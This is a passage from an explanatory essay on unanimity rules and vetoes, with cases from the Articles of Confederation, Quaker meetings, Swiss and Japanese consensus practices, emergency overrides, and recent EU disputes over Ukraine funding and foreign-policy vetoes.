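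Congress tried again in April 1783 with a new plan that a committee including Hamilton and Madison had worked on (Center for the Study of the American Constitution, *Grant of Temporary Power to Collect Import Duties*, 2024). This time the duty would end after 25 years and the states would appoint the collectors. Johnson explains that New York accepted only on condition that its own officials and courts administer the duty and that it have the right to pay Congress in New York paper money. Congress could not repay Dutch lenders with that money, and other states would have demanded the same right, so Congress treated New York's answer as a refusal. Under the Articles, that refusal was enough to defeat the plan (Center for the Study of the American Constitution, *The Incorporation of State-Guaranteed Rights unto the Confederation Government, 1783–1786*, 2024).

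New York had approved the 1781 proposal while British troops occupied New York City. Once it recovered the harbour, it imposed its own import duty, which raised between a third and more than half of the state's revenue. Many of the goods were sold on to buyers in New Jersey and Connecticut, so New York was in effect taxing its neighbours. Buchanan and Tullock expected people to agree more easily before they know who will gain from a rule. New York agreed at that stage, but its consent did not last until all the other states had given theirs.

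The other states could in principle have compensated New York for its lost revenue. But Congress had little money to offer, which was why it needed the duty, and each of the other states would have preferred the rest to pay.

### Why the states paid anything

Without the duty, Congress relied on requisitions, requests for each state to pay a share of the budget. Nine states could approve a requisition, but Congress had no way to make any state pay. In a 1786 circular published by Documenting the American South, the Treasury reported that the states had paid about $3.45 million of the $11.98 million requested since September 1782, or 29%. The amount requested seems to include $3.78 million from an August 1786 requisition, recorded in another document in the collection, although the count of payments stopped in June. If that requisition is excluded, the states had paid 42% of the amount requested.

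The states' payments to Congress fell over time. They paid about half of what Congress requested in 1781 and 1782, according to the magazine *Financial History* (2017). They paid only 2% of the August 1786 request, according to *Financial History* (2015), though Johnson says they paid nothing.

Keith Dougherty thinks that even the states' partial payments need explaining. Suppose each dollar spent on a common army gives every state 20 cents' worth of protection. The 13 states together gain $2.60, but a state that pays the dollar loses 80 cents overall. In *Collective Action and the Provision of Public Goods* (2000), Dougherty shows that in theory at most one state should typically contribute. In *Collective Action under the Articles of Confederation* (2000), he argues that states paid when doing so brought local gains. He tested this with records of troop movements and the federal debt each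 state's residents held.

Hamilton had noticed the same pattern in the war, when states near the fighting strained beyond their means to supply their shares of soldiers, while most of the distant states made little effort. *An Empirical Test of Federalist and Anti-Federalist Theories of State Contributions, 1775-1783* (2009) examines whether states contributed out of self-interest or out of duty to the union. With one caveat, the troop data fit self-interest better.

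The economist Russell Sobel (1999) defended the system, arguing that Congress collected a larger share of what it requested than the states collected of their own taxes, or than the federal government collected under the new Constitution. Dougherty (2001), in *Defending the Articles of Confederation*, replied that the real issue was whether the union could supply enough of the public goods it needed. The Treasury circular supports Dougherty. After paying for the civil government, Congress had only about $39,000 in coin left from two and a half years of the states' payments for its other debts. Cain and Dougherty (1999), in *Suppressing Shays' Rebellion*, add that the states could have afforded a national army when indebted farmers rose up in Massachusetts in 1786, but withheld the money.

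### Nine states go ahead

The 1787 Philadelphia convention bypassed the unanimity rule. Its Constitution would take effect once nine states had ratified it, but only among the states that did so. A state could still refuse to join, but it could no longer keep the others under the Articles.

This changed the reversion point for anyone who held out. Under the Articles, New York could reject a proposal and keep both the union and its import duty, but now a refusal might leave it outside a union of its neighbours. Johnson writes that more than 70% of the delegates to New York's ratifying convention were elected as opponents of the Constitution. The ninth state ratified while they were meeting, and New York City might plausibly have broken away to join the new union, leaving the rest of the state without a port. Enough opponents changed sides for New York to ratify in July 1788.

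Rhode Island did not ratify the Constitution until May 1790, after the United States Senate had voted to cut off trade with it. All 13 states had then consented, but Rhode Island's consent shows only that it preferred joining to isolation, not that it preferred the Constitution to the Articles.

New York may have lost more by vetoing the impost than it would have by accepting it. The duty proposed in 1783 would have been temporary and would have let the states choose the collectors, whereas the Constitution gave Congress lasting control over import duties. Johnson thinks the confederation might have survived with minor changes if Congress had obtained its duty, though he acknowledges this is speculation.

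The new Congress could tax by majority vote and collect the money directly from importers. States still use unanimity for agreements among themselves. Only about 200 such compacts exist today, and most involve few states, according to *A Collective-Action Theory of the Constitution's Federal Structure*, a Volokh Conspiracy post by the legal scholar Neil Siegel. He argues that holdouts, free-riding and disagreement become much harder to overcome as the number of states grows.

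### A rich member and a common enemy

No American state could fill Holland's role in the Dutch Republic. Virginia had the largest share of the 1786 requisition, about 17% of the amount due in coin. Holland would have had to pay 1.7 times its usual share to fund its confederation's budget alone, and Virginia nearly six times. The American confederation could not rely on force either. Madison and Hamilton thought that a confederation could coerce its members only if one of them was stronger than all the rest, and several American states were about equally strong.

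The Americans also lost their common enemy early. In *The History of State Compliance* (2000), Dougherty writes that the states were better able to raise money at the end of the war but less willing to hand it over. The Dutch fought Spain until 1648, with one long truce, and fought France repeatedly from 1672 to 1713.

When those wars ended, the Dutch ran into similar trouble. Provinces fell behind with their payments, and in 1715 the union's treasury ran out of money and closed for nine months. The provinces called a special assembly the following year to reform the system but could not agree on any major change.

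## Consensus institutions that have lasted: Quaker meetings, Swiss government and Japanese firms

The Dutch provinces cooperated best when at war, but defenders of consensus think a group can manage without a common enemy if its members have the right habits. Their oldest example is the Religious Society of Friends, or Quakers, a Christian movement that George Fox began in England in 1647. Quakers have made decisions without voting for over three centuries. A Quaker who defends the method in C4SS's *Non-Coercive Collective Decision-Making* admits that it can be slow and painful but insists that it works. Swiss government and Japanese companies are other well-known examples.

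### How a Quaker meeting decides

Quakers make decisions at a meeting for business, which they treat as a form of worship and begin in silence. According to Quakers in Britain's *General counsel on church affairs*, they do not vote, because they believe voting would emphasise their divisions and hinder them from seeking God's will. A clerk introduces each item, listens to the discussion and drafts a minute stating the "sense of the meeting", the conclusion the members seem to have reached. Members can correct the draft, and it becomes a decision only when they accept it. If they are divided, the clerk may ask for silence or postpone the matter to a later meeting.

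*Beyond Majority Rule* (1983), by the Jesuit priest Michael Sheeran, draws on two years he spent attending such meetings and interviewing about 150 members of Philadelphia Yearly Meeting, the regional body for Quakers around the city. One of his examples, taken from an earlier Quaker writer, concerns a meeting whose burial ground was full. Some members wanted to enlarge it, but others objected that this would take space from a school playground. The clerk recorded no decision. Six months later, tempers had cooled, and the members agreed on a small extension for people who already belonged, with other arrangements for the future. A vote on the first evening would have saved six months, but it would have left one side defeated on a subject both sides felt deeply about.

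Silence can also change minds. In 1948 the United Nations asked the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker relief agency, to take responsibility for refugees in the Gaza Strip. A former employee told Sheeran that every board member who spoke thought the job was too big, but that after ten or fifteen minutes of silent prayer they all wanted to accept it. The board was unanimous both before and after, so the change came from the silence rather than from anyone's veto.

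### Standing aside and blocking

Quakers prefer the word "unity" to "unanimity" because members often accept a decision they still think mistaken. Sheeran found that they have several ways of objecting, with different consequences:

| What the objector does | What usually happens |
|---|---|
| Says "I disagree but do not wish to stand in the way" | The meeting goes ahead at once |
| Asks the clerk to record the opposition in the minute | The meeting goes ahead, but more hesitantly |
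| Is "unable to unite" with the proposal | The meeting postpones the decision |
| Deliberately stays away | Others notice, but the meeting may still go ahead |

Members who disagree with a proposal but do not wish to stand in the way stand aside, while those who cannot unite with it block it. This distinction makes consensus much more practical. Suppose that 50 members each have an independent 2% chance of opposing a proposal. The meeting will fail to agree 64% of the time if every opponent blocks, but less than 10% of the time if only one opponent in ten blocks and the rest stand aside.

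Sheeran found that standing aside also left objectors feeling some duty to make the decision work, because they could have delayed it and chose not to. At the 1975 Yearly Meeting, one group objected to a growing budget for social work in Philadelphia, which did little for their own community outside the city. It was late, and the clerk declared the budget approved before they had withdrawn their objection. Some of them said weeks later that they had never really wanted to block it. But the clerk had taken away their chance to give way voluntarily, and many members still resented the incident months later.

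A Quaker meeting will delay a decision longer if the objection concerns a principle, if several people share it, or if the objector has a reputation for wisdom. It will wait less time if the matter is urgent. Meanwhile, respected members talk to the objector, and each conversation adds to the pressure to give way. If the meeting considers an objection frivolous, it may go ahead anyway. Many of the people Sheeran interviewed joked that their own meeting's dispute would last until a member or two had died.

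Clerks have a good deal of hidden power. In judging whether a meeting is united, they give more weight to members with experience of the subject or a reputation for good judgment. They also choose the order of business and whom to call on. Sheeran describes a committee that one respected member stalled for weeks by objecting to every proposal. When the regular clerk returned from a trip and took over from a less confident deputy, the committee listened to the objections and quickly moved on. Sheeran thought clerks rarely abused this power. But Philadelphia's Quakers split in 1827 partly because a clerk had called on city businessmen far more often than on farmers.

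Official advice discourages blocking too. Quakers in Britain tell members to be "reluctant to prevent the acceptance of a minute" that the general body thinks right. Northern Yearly Meeting's *How We Do Business*, written for Quakers in the American Midwest, defines unity as agreement among "all or nearly all" of those present. A Quaker therefore has a strong right to be heard and can usually force a delay, but cannot rely on having a veto. This supports Krick's view that consensus gives objectors less power than it appears to.

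### Common and conflicting interests

Quakers often find dramatic questions easier than mundane ones. During the Vietnam War, the Service Committee decided to send penicillin to North Vietnam, even though doing so broke federal law. One of its board members told Sheeran that this was a good example of Quaker decision-making, and that the real trouble came over "property, budgets, graveyards". Others said that when committees divided money, the one that pushed hardest often got its way.

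The need for agreement can also produce a weak compromise. One meeting spent three sessions on whether to publish a picture of an antiwar vigil in a newspaper, and settled on a version that offended fewer people but, in one member's opinion, was less effective. The founders of Swarthmore, a Quaker institution near Philadelphia, disagreed about whether it should be a college or a preparatory school. They opened it as both, and its teachers struggled for years over which should come first.

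The political scientist Jane Mansbridge offered an explanation for this pattern in *Beyond Adversary Democracy* (1980). She had studied a Vermont town meeting and a city crisis centre whose 41 staff members decided by consensus. She argued that consensus suits people with common interests, who can look for the best answer together. When interests conflict, consensus can hide the conflict, and members with less confidence or standing may lose without anyone noticing. She thought groups with conflicting interests should admit they disagree and use procedures, such as voting, that protect everyone's interests equally.

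Ruth, Omar and Jen could use a Quaker meeting to find out which washing machine is most reliable. The meeting would help less with deciding how much Jen should pay, because she would still do most of her laundry at her parents' house.

### Eighty-eight years to ban slaveholding

The Quakers' hardest conflict of interest was over slavery. In April 1688, four Quakers from Germantown, near Philadelphia, wrote a protest against it that asked readers whether they would want to be sold themselves. According to notes added to the document, reproduced in the National Park Service's *Germantown Friends' First Protest Against Slavery, 1688* (2025), the monthly meeting found the matter too weighty to "meddle with" and sent it to the quarterly meeting, which passed it on to the Yearly Meeting for the same reason. The Yearly Meeting declined to give a judgment and did not ban slaveholding among its members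 until 1776.

For much of that time, majority rule would probably have made little difference. The men who led the Yearly Meeting in the 1730s were mostly wealthy, and many of them owned slaves (Soderlund, *Quakers and Slavery*, 1985). They also controlled what other members could publish. A committee had to approve manuscripts, and by the 1740s at least five of its seven members were enslavers, according to *Scripture, Silence, and Institutional Power* (2026). Consensus depends on people hearing one another's arguments, but slaveholders could keep antislavery arguments out of print.

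Quakers who ignored the committee risked disownment, meaning expulsion. The most provocative of them, Benjamin Lay, came to the Yearly Meeting of 1738 with a hollowed-out book containing a bladder of red juice. He compared slaveholding to stabbing people through the heart, then drove a sword through the book and splattered the people near him. The Yearly Meeting publicly repudiated him and his writings.

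Reformers who stayed within the rules made slow progress. Chester Monthly Meeting called for action against buying imported slaves in 1711, and tried again in 1715, 1716 and 1729. The Yearly Meeting replied in 1716 by asking members to avoid such purchases so as not to offend those who objected, but added that this was "only caution and not Censure". In 1730 it asked local meetings to admonish buyers. A majority that could have outvoted Chester might not have offered even the caution, so the search for unity gave the antislavery minority some influence as well as protecting the slaveholders.

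By the early 1750s, opponents of slavery were taking control of the Yearly Meeting, and in 1754 it published a paper condemning slavery. In 1758, some members still wanted to wait. The preacher John Woolman replied that God might answer further delay with "terrible things in righteousness". Friends Journal's *Philadelphia Yearly Meeting, 1758* credits his speech with ending the hesitation. Woolman wrote in his journal, excerpted in Philadelphia Reflections' *John Woolman Reports on Yearly Meeting, 1758*, that slaveholders took part in the debate.

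The meeting urged members to free their slaves and sent Woolman and others to visit the owners. It also barred members who persisted in buying or selling slaves from its business meetings, so some of the people most likely to object had no say in its decisions. But owning slaves did not become grounds for disownment until 1776. If the reformers could have won a vote to ban slave-owning in 1758, waiting for unity kept people who had no voice in the meeting enslaved for up to 18 more years.

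The long effort at persuasion led most owners to comply. Local committees visited them repeatedly, and many freed their slaves before the ban. According to Haverford College's *Manumitted* (2021), no member was disowned until 1778. Philadelphia's monthly meeting disowned seven slaveholders that year and one the next, and in 1783 it reported that none of its members owned slaves. Some meetings also arranged back pay. The heirs of one former owner agreed to pay a freed man, Caesar, the £5 he was owed for each of nine years he had worked in slavery as an adult. According to Friends Journal's *Inside the 339 Manumissions and Beyond Project*, Haverford College holds documents freeing 339 people between 1765 and 1790.

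Pennsylvania's legislature, which decided by majority, passed an abolition law in 1780 that applied only to children born after that date and allowed them to be kept in service until they were 28. The Quakers acted earlier and went further, but they could expel anyone who refused to comply, while the legislature had to make a law for everyone. Soderlund thinks the Quaker reformers succeeded only after diluting their aims to win wider support, and *Why Quakers and Slavery?* finds that Quakers had any kind of consensus about slavery only between 1758 and 1827.

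### Swiss compromise and the threat of a referendum

Switzerland's formal rules rely on majorities, despite its reputation for governing by consensus. Parliament elects the seven members of the government, the Federal Council, one at a time by majority vote. The Council also decides by majority, as do voters in referendums. Constitutional amendments need a majority of both voters and cantons, the Swiss equivalent of states.

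Broad agreement is partly a custom. Councillors are expected to defend the Council's decisions in public even if they voted against them, which resembles standing aside in a Quaker meeting. In 1959 the four main parties also began to share the Council's seats in a ratio of 2:2:2:1, known as the magic formula. No law requires the formula, and parliament changed it in 2003, when the right-wing Swiss People's Party gained a second seat. In 2007 parliament refused to re-elect the party's best-known politician, Christoph Blocher, and the party did not again hold two seats it recognised as its own until 2015. The formula also leaves out some parties, such as the Greens, who won nearly 10% of the vote in 2023 but have no seat.

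The threat of a referendum gives Swiss parties a reason to compromise. Opponents of a new law can force a popular vote on it by collecting 50,000 signatures, about 1% of the electorate, within 100 days. If a law is worth 100 to its supporters but has a 40% chance of losing the vote, its expected value to them is 60. They should therefore accept any compromise worth more than 60 that would keep opponents from collecting signatures.

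The Swiss political scientist Leonhard Neidhart argued in 1970 that the threat of a referendum had turned the country's politics into a system of negotiation. In the decades after Switzerland introduced the optional referendum in 1874, Catholic Conservatives used it to defeat one law after another. In 1891 the Radicals, who had held every seat on the Federal Council since 1848, let them join it.

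The Swiss government also tries to find out early who might oppose a law. Before a major bill goes to parliament, it sends a draft to the cantons, parties and interest groups for comment. Opponents force a referendum on fewer than one law in ten.

The threat of a referendum is much weaker than a veto. A small group can force a national vote, but it needs a majority to win, so a group with an unpopular grievance has little bargaining power. In Poland, a foreign power could block a law by bribing one deputy, which would not have worked in Switzerland.

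The referendum has also delayed reforms. In 1959, the year the magic formula began, two-thirds of the men who voted refused to give women the vote in federal elections. Male voters approved it only in 1971, decades after most of Europe. Parliament had supported the change both times, but changing the constitution required a popular vote, and only men could take part. A majority caused this delay, rather than a lone objector. But the Swiss system gives parties a reason to satisfy people who can threaten a referendum, and women could not sign the petitions or vote. Maternity insurance, which a constitutional article called for in 1945, began only in 2005, after voters had rejected several plans.

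Swiss politics may also be growing less consensual. Pascal Sciarini, Manuel Fischer and Denise Traber compared important decisions from the 1970s and the early 2000s in *Political Decision-Making in Switzerland* (2015). They found that early consultation had become less important, while parliament had become more important and more divided.

### Slow decisions in Japanese firms

Many Japanese companies make decisions by a procedure called *ringi*. A junior or middle manager writes a proposal and circulates it to the departments it would affect, then to more senior managers. Each approves it by stamping it with a personal seal. By some accounts, a manager with doubts could stamp it sideways or upside down, which let the proposal through but left a sign of disagreement. A Quaker who asks for the minute to record opposition does something similar.

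Much of the bargaining happens before the proposal is written. The drafter visits the people concerned, hears their objections and adjusts the plan. This groundwork is called *nemawashi*, a gardening term for preparing a tree's roots before moving it. By the time the proposal circulates, the seals mostly confirm an existing agreement. Anyone who first objects at that stage embarrasses the drafter and everyone who has already approved.

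The management writer Peter Drucker praised this style in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1971. He argued that Japanese companies decide slowly but act quickly, because the people who have to carry out a decision already understand and accept it. If he was right, companies should be compared on the total time they take to decide and act. A company that takes six months to decide and six to act will finish before one that decides in two months but needs a year to overcome resistance.

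Researchers have rarely tested this claim on *ringi* itself. The best-known related figures come from Kim Clark and Takahiro Fujimoto's study of how long carmakers took to develop new models in the 1980s. Japanese makers averaged about 46 months and 1.7 million engineering hours per model, compared with 60 months and 3.1 million hours for American makers. *The Machine That Changed the World* (1990), by James Womack, Daniel Jones and Daniel Roos, attributes part of the difference to Japanese teams settling their conflicts at the start of a project, while Western teams often put them off.

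These figures fit Drucker's argument, but they are weak evidence about vetoes. The fastest Japanese projects also had powerful leaders and worked closely with their suppliers. Letting a leader settle disputes between departments is almost the opposite of requiring every department to consent.

More recent evidence is less favorable. In the 2023 digital competitiveness ranking by IMD, a Swiss business school, Japan came last of 64 economies for the agility of its companies. That score comes from a survey of executives, not from measurements of how long decisions take, and *ringi* is only one possible reason for it. Still, a method that worked well for improving cars may be too slow for a fast-changing software market. During the pandemic in 2020, some Japanese employees working from home still had to travel to the office to stamp documents.

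*Ringi* also operates within a hierarchy. The president or another senior executive gives the final approval and can usually overrule a department that refuses. Senior managers may prompt a junior manager to propose what they already want. The procedure gives many people a chance to object, but their power to stop a plan depends on their superiors.

### What keeps agreement workable

None of these institutions gives every participant a dependable veto. They differ in how they deal with someone who won't agree:

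| | What a lone objector can do | What happens if agreement fails |
|---|---|---|
| Quaker meeting | Delay, or block if others respect the objection | The meeting waits, goes ahead anyway or, rarely, splits |
| Swiss Federal Council | Argue, then defend the decision in public | The majority decides |
| Japanese company | Raise doubts beforehand or withhold a seal | A senior manager decides |

The participants are also a selected group. Quakers join a religious community or choose to remain in the one they grew up in. Swiss councillors need votes from other parties to be elected, which favours people who can work with opponents. Large Japanese companies have traditionally hired young people and kept them for decades. In each case, people who object unreasonably will soon need something from the colleagues they have annoyed. Van Elteren and Kleshnina's silent opponent gives way for the same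 reason. A Polish deputy with a magnate's protection had much less reason to care what the chamber thought of him.

It also matters how easily members can leave, which differs among the three institutions. A Quaker can leave the meeting, and a Swiss party can go into opposition and campaign in referendums. Japanese employees with lifetime jobs have traditionally found it harder to move to an equally good job, so their agreement may owe more to pressure than to consent.

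Most decisions in a Quaker meeting also have low stakes. The meeting cannot tax its members by force or send them to war, so a member who stands aside usually risks little. Slavery was an exception, because freeing slaves cost owners a lot of money and keeping them enslaved did terrible harm to people outside the meeting. The Quakers needed decades of argument, and finally expulsions, to settle the issue.

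Long survival is weak evidence that consensus would work elsewhere, because groups that tried it and gave up are easy to overlook. The Jesuits, Sheeran's own order, made decisions in a similar way when they began in 1540 but lost the practice within a generation. When they and other Catholic communities revived it in the 1970s, they ran into constant trouble because members mistrusted one another and could not put their own interests aside. But Swarthmore's largely non-Quaker faculty managed to use the Quaker method, so a shared faith is not essential.

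Sheeran also warned that a group isn't necessarily using the Quaker method just because nobody votes no. The United States Senate uses unanimous consent mainly to get through uncontroversial business quickly. Committees at the United Nations often avoid a vote so that governments can accept a compromise without going on record against their official policies. In both cases, members can go along with a decision without changing their minds or feeling responsible for making it work.

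Of the three institutions, only the Quakers have neither a vote nor a boss to settle matters when consensus fails. When Philadelphia's Quakers could no longer tolerate their differences in 1827, they split into two yearly meetings, which did not reunite until 1955.

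## Emergency overrides and ways around a veto

Unlike the Quakers, many groups whose members hold vetoes have an override, a procedure that lets them act without everyone's consent in stated circumstances.

Suppose a pipe bursts in the flat while Jen is on a long flight. A plumber would charge €300, and the damage grows by the hour. If all three tenants must approve any spending, Ruth and Omar can't hire one. The three could have agreed in advance that any two tenants may order urgent repairs. But if the same two also decide what counts as urgent, they can label any purchase urgent, even a television, and the flat in effect has majority rule. If Jen has to agree that there is an emergency, she keeps her full veto and the repair has to wait until she can be reached.

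The tenants could avoid both problems by letting the landlord declare emergencies or by capping what two of them may spend before Jen gets back.

### Who declares an emergency

| | Who can set the veto aside | For how long | Can one member prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman dictatorship | One consul, usually on the Senate's advice | Six months at most | Not normally |
| Polish confederated session | Nobles who form a league | Until the league dissolves | No |
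| United Nations General Assembly, since 1950 | Nine of the 15 Security Council members, or most UN members | No fixed limit | No |
| Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) | Every state except the offender | No fixed limit | Yes, any state except the offender |
| Swiss emergency ordinance | A majority of the seven-member government | Six months, unless the government sends parliament a bill | No |

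The Roman Republic had two consuls who could block each other. In a crisis, one of them could name a dictator, who outranked both and had no colleague to stop him. By custom the consul named someone else, so he did not gain power by declaring the emergency. Romans appointed dozens of dictators before 202 BC, often for minor tasks such as holding elections, and the dictators stepped down on time. After that, nobody held the office until 82 BC, when Sulla took it without a time limit after capturing Rome with his army. Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC.

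Machiavelli argued in his *Discourses on Livy* that long military commands had ruined the Roman republic, but that the dictatorship had served it well. He thought that a state without a lawful override must either perish in a crisis or break its own rules, and that breaking them for a good purpose sets a precedent others can use to do harm.

Poland's override had much weaker limits. Nobles could form a confederation, a league with a declared aim, and a Sejm held under a confederation decided by majority, so the liberum veto did not apply. No independent body judged whether there was an emergency. Reformers used a confederated session to curb the veto in 1764 and another to pass the constitution of 1791. But Russia also used confederated sessions to get its treaty accepted in 1768 and to have the Sejm approve the partitions of 1772 and 1793. Tadeusz Reytan protested in 1773 to stop the session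 from becoming a confederated one. The veto therefore gave nobles no protection against the loss of a province, though they could use it to block a tax. The constitution of 1791 abolished both confederations and the veto.

The United Nations has an override that a large enough group of members can start, but it produces only nonbinding recommendations. Each of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto its substantive decisions. In 1950, after the Soviet Union had begun to block action on the Korean War, the General Assembly adopted a resolution called Uniting for Peace. It lets the Assembly take up a threat to peace when a veto has stopped the Council, and recommend measures, including armed force. The Council's vote to call an emergency session of the Assembly is procedural, so no permanent member can veto it.

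In 1956 Britain and France vetoed UN Security Council action over their attack on Egypt, so the General Assembly called for a ceasefire and created a peacekeeping force. Both countries withdrew, though under heavy American pressure. In 2022, 141 states voted in the Assembly to demand that Russia leave Ukraine, and five voted against. Russia ignored the demand, since the Assembly can only make recommendations.

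The OSCE, whose members include Russia and the United States, decides by consensus. In 1992 its members agreed that they could take political steps against a state without its consent if it had committed "clear, gross and uncorrected violations" of its commitments. They used this rule, known as consensus minus one, to suspend Yugoslavia later that year. A single ally of the offender can block the rule, so the OSCE could not use it against Russia in 2022 because Belarus would have objected. The European Union has the same problem. Before it can suspend a member's voting rights, all the other governments must agree that the member has seriously and persistently violated the Union's values, and for years Poland and Hungary promised to protect each other.

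Swiss emergency law mainly bypasses parliament and the threat of a referendum. The constitution lets the Federal Council issue temporary ordinances against serious threats to public order or security. The Council used this power in March 2023, when Credit Suisse, one of the country's two largest banks, was close to collapse. UBS took over the bank without the shareholder votes that Swiss law normally requires. The government also committed 109 billion francs in guarantees, which six members of parliament approved on behalf of the rest. One chamber voted against the guarantees a few weeks later, but they were already binding.

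In October 2025 a federal court ruled that the financial regulator had no valid legal basis for wiping out about 16 billion francs of Credit Suisse bonds during the rescue. The regulator and UBS appealed. By then Credit Suisse no longer existed, so the bondholders could hope for money but not for a reversal of the takeover.

### From the empty chair to majority voting

The European Union's founding treaty of 1957 provided for more majority voting from 1966. France's president, Charles de Gaulle, objected, and for seven months his ministers stayed away from the Council, where the six governments took decisions. They returned after the Luxembourg compromise of January 1966, in which the governments agreed to try to find a solution everyone could accept when a majority decision touched a member's "very important interests". France added that discussion must then continue until everyone agreed,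 but the other five disagreed, and all six recorded the disagreement. The compromise had no legal force, but for most of the next two decades governments seldom voted even where the treaty allowed it.

The informal veto depended on other members' willingness to honour it. In 1982 Britain tried to block an increase in farm prices to get a better deal on its budget payments. Most of the other members, including France, voted the increase through. They did not accept that farm prices were the British interest at stake.

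The Single European Act of 1987 moved most laws for the common market to qualified majority voting, and later treaties extended it to most legislation. A qualified majority now requires 15 of the 27 states, with at least 65% of the population. In *Institutional Reform and Decision-Making Efficiency in the European Union* (2000), the political scientists Heiner Schulz and Thomas König examined thousands of proposals from 1984 to 1995. They found that proposals passed faster where a qualified majority was enough, and more slowly where the European Parliament had a larger role.

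Part of the difference may reflect which subjects governments moved to majority voting. They chose common market laws because they wanted to finish the market by the end of 1992, and they might have hurried those laws under unanimity too. But majority voting can speed up decisions even when no government is outvoted. Usually none votes against the final text, since each knows that the others can go ahead without it.

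### Leaving the dissenter out

In EU foreign policy, a government can abstain so that a decision passes, then decline to carry it out. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Future of the European Union* (2026) describes this procedure, called constructive abstention, as one of the main alternatives to changing the treaties. Cyprus used it in 2008 when the EU sent a mission to Kosovo, which Cyprus does not recognise. The decision fails if a third of the members, representing a third of the population, formally abstain in this way.

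Outside foreign policy, at least nine governments can use enhanced cooperation to adopt a law that binds only themselves. They need a qualified majority's approval and the Parliament's consent, and must show that the whole Union cannot act within a reasonable time. Governments have used the procedure successfully only five times since 1999, according to *EU support for Ukraine for 2026–2027* (Peters, Przetacznik and Maes, 2026).

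The fifth was a loan of €90 billion to Ukraine. Hungary objected to joint borrowing, so in December 2025 the leaders agreed that Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic would take no part. The other 24 states will pay the interest, about €3 billion a year. This is like Ruth and Omar buying the washing machine without charging Jen. Her veto was mainly meant to protect her from losing €100, and she no longer faces that loss.

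The EU's €90 billion loan to Ukraine needed three laws. A qualified majority could pass two of them, but the third, which let the EU budget guarantee the loan, required unanimity. In February 2026 Prime Minister Viktor Orbán threatened to block that law until Russian oil again flowed to Hungary through a pipeline in Ukraine, as Sinico (2026) reported in *Hungary threatens veto of €90 billion EU loan to Ukraine*. He had accepted the loan in December, and Hungary would owe nothing for it. Three days after the threat, Hungary blocked the law and also held up new sanctions on Russia.

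Hungary lifted its veto in April, according to *EU approves €90 billion loan for Ukraine after Hungary lifts controversial veto* (Liboreiro, 2026). By then Orbán had lost an election and Ukraine had announced that the pipeline was repaired, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. Exempting Hungary from the decision had removed its need for protection, but it could still hold out because one part of the plan required every member's consent.

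### Freezing Russian assets by majority vote

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the Union froze the Russian central bank's assets under sanctions that all governments had to agree to renew every six months. On 12 December 2025, it moved the freeze to a treaty provision, Article 122, which allows measures "appropriate to the economic situation" in a spirit of solidarity. The Commission, the Union's executive, must propose such a measure, and a qualified majority of governments can adopt it without a vote in the Parliament. Twenty-five governments voted for the freeze and two against, according to LaPresse's *EU countries give green light to indefinite freeze on Russian assets* (2025).

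The change also reversed the default. *Article 122 TFEU* (Kreilinger, 2025) explains that the freeze now continues until a qualified majority amends the regulation. The Commission will review it every year, starting by the end of 2026. Hungary lost its power to release the money, and governments that later change their minds will need 15 states to release it.

Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) disputes the freeze's legal basis, arguing that the measure is still mainly foreign policy and so needs unanimity, whatever its economic justification. The regulation cites serious economic difficulties that Russia's war has caused within the Union. That description is plausible, but governments could say something similar about many foreign crises. If the Union's courts rejected the economic justification, the freeze could again depend on the consent of every government.

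Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta voted for the freeze but reportedly added a statement that it should not be a precedent for avoiding unanimity. Three days later Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, suggested using Article 122 again, this time to lend the frozen money to Ukraine. Most of the money was in Belgium, whose government feared Russian retaliation and lawsuits. Belgium had no formal veto over the plan, as the Max Planck Society's *Frozen assets* points out, but the leaders gave way to Belgium and chose joint borrowing instead. The legal scholar Dimitri Spieker sees this as solidarity with the country that would have borne most of the risk. Similarly, under the Luxembourg compromise, governments that could have outvoted a member chose not to.

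IEP Bocconi's *The European Council That Quietly Ended the Era of the National Veto* argued that the December decisions marked a decisive shift, because obstructing so large a majority had become too damaging for the governments doing it. That conclusion was premature, as Hungary blocked the loan two months later.

### A switch that needs every government

The treaties contain passerelle clauses that can be used to abolish many of the remaining vetoes without rewriting the treaties. These clauses let the leaders move a subject from unanimity to qualified majority voting, but only by a unanimous decision. Under the general clause, any national parliament can also stop the change. Another clause applies only to foreign policy and excludes military and defence decisions.

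Such a clause can go unused because a unanimity rule is self-stable, in Barbera and Jackson's sense, as long as one member prefers it to each alternative. According to Ionta and Wax in *Les Allemands proposent un plan à l'UE pour contourner les vetos nationaux*, small states see unanimity as a possible safeguard because large states can more easily assemble 65% of the population.

PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Europe beyond unanimity on security* argued that Orbán's defeat gave the Union a short time to use the foreign policy clause before another government adopted his methods. Vetoes continued after his defeat. In August 2026 Slovenia stopped the Union from criticising new Israeli settlement plans, and Hungary under its new prime minister, Péter Magyar, also blocked a step in Ukraine's application for membership.

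On 1 September, 11 governments led by Germany called for limits on foreign policy vetoes. They warned in a letter that without such limits "we will have legitimacy but no strength", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *11 EU states push to curb foreign policy vetoes*. They asked governments to use constructive abstention more, stop linking foreign policy to unrelated disputes, and raise objections early and explain them. These requests need no new rule, but a government that wants something badly enough can ignore them. The 11 include the Union's two most populous states, but they would need four more governments for a qualified majority and 16 more to use the clause.

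Enlargement makes the question more urgent, as the Commission has long argued. If each member independently had a 1% chance of blocking a proposal, the proposal would fail 24% of the time with 27 members and 30% with 35.

The Commission's plan of 6 October 2026, summarized in Albanian Daily News' *EU Roadmap for a Larger Union* (2026), would use the passerelle clauses for sanctions, other parts of foreign policy and measures against tax fraud. Governments would also decide by qualified majority on intermediate steps in membership talks, such as opening a group of subjects for negotiation, but admitting a new member would still take unanimity. BiEPAG's *How to Overcome the Veto?* notes that the treaties do not require unanimity for the intermediate steps. The requirement comes from the frameworks that governments adopt for talks with each candidate.

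Ten days later the leaders had only "taken note" of the plan, according to Notimérica's *Los líderes europeos defienden reformar la UE para prepararla a su ampliación* (2026). Krasniqi (2026) reports in *EU leaders task officials with shaping enlargement 'proposals'* that the leaders asked their governments to review it.

The plan would protect outvoted states in two ways. Under the Ioannina mechanism, a group too small to block a measure can make the Council keep seeking wider agreement for a reasonable time. The emergency brake is stronger. Where foreign policy already allows majority voting, a government can stop a vote by citing "vital and stated reasons of national policy". The matter can then go to the leaders, who must decide unanimously. This turns the Luxembourg compromise into law and adds a requirement that the objector give reasons.

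### Majority rule with a veto

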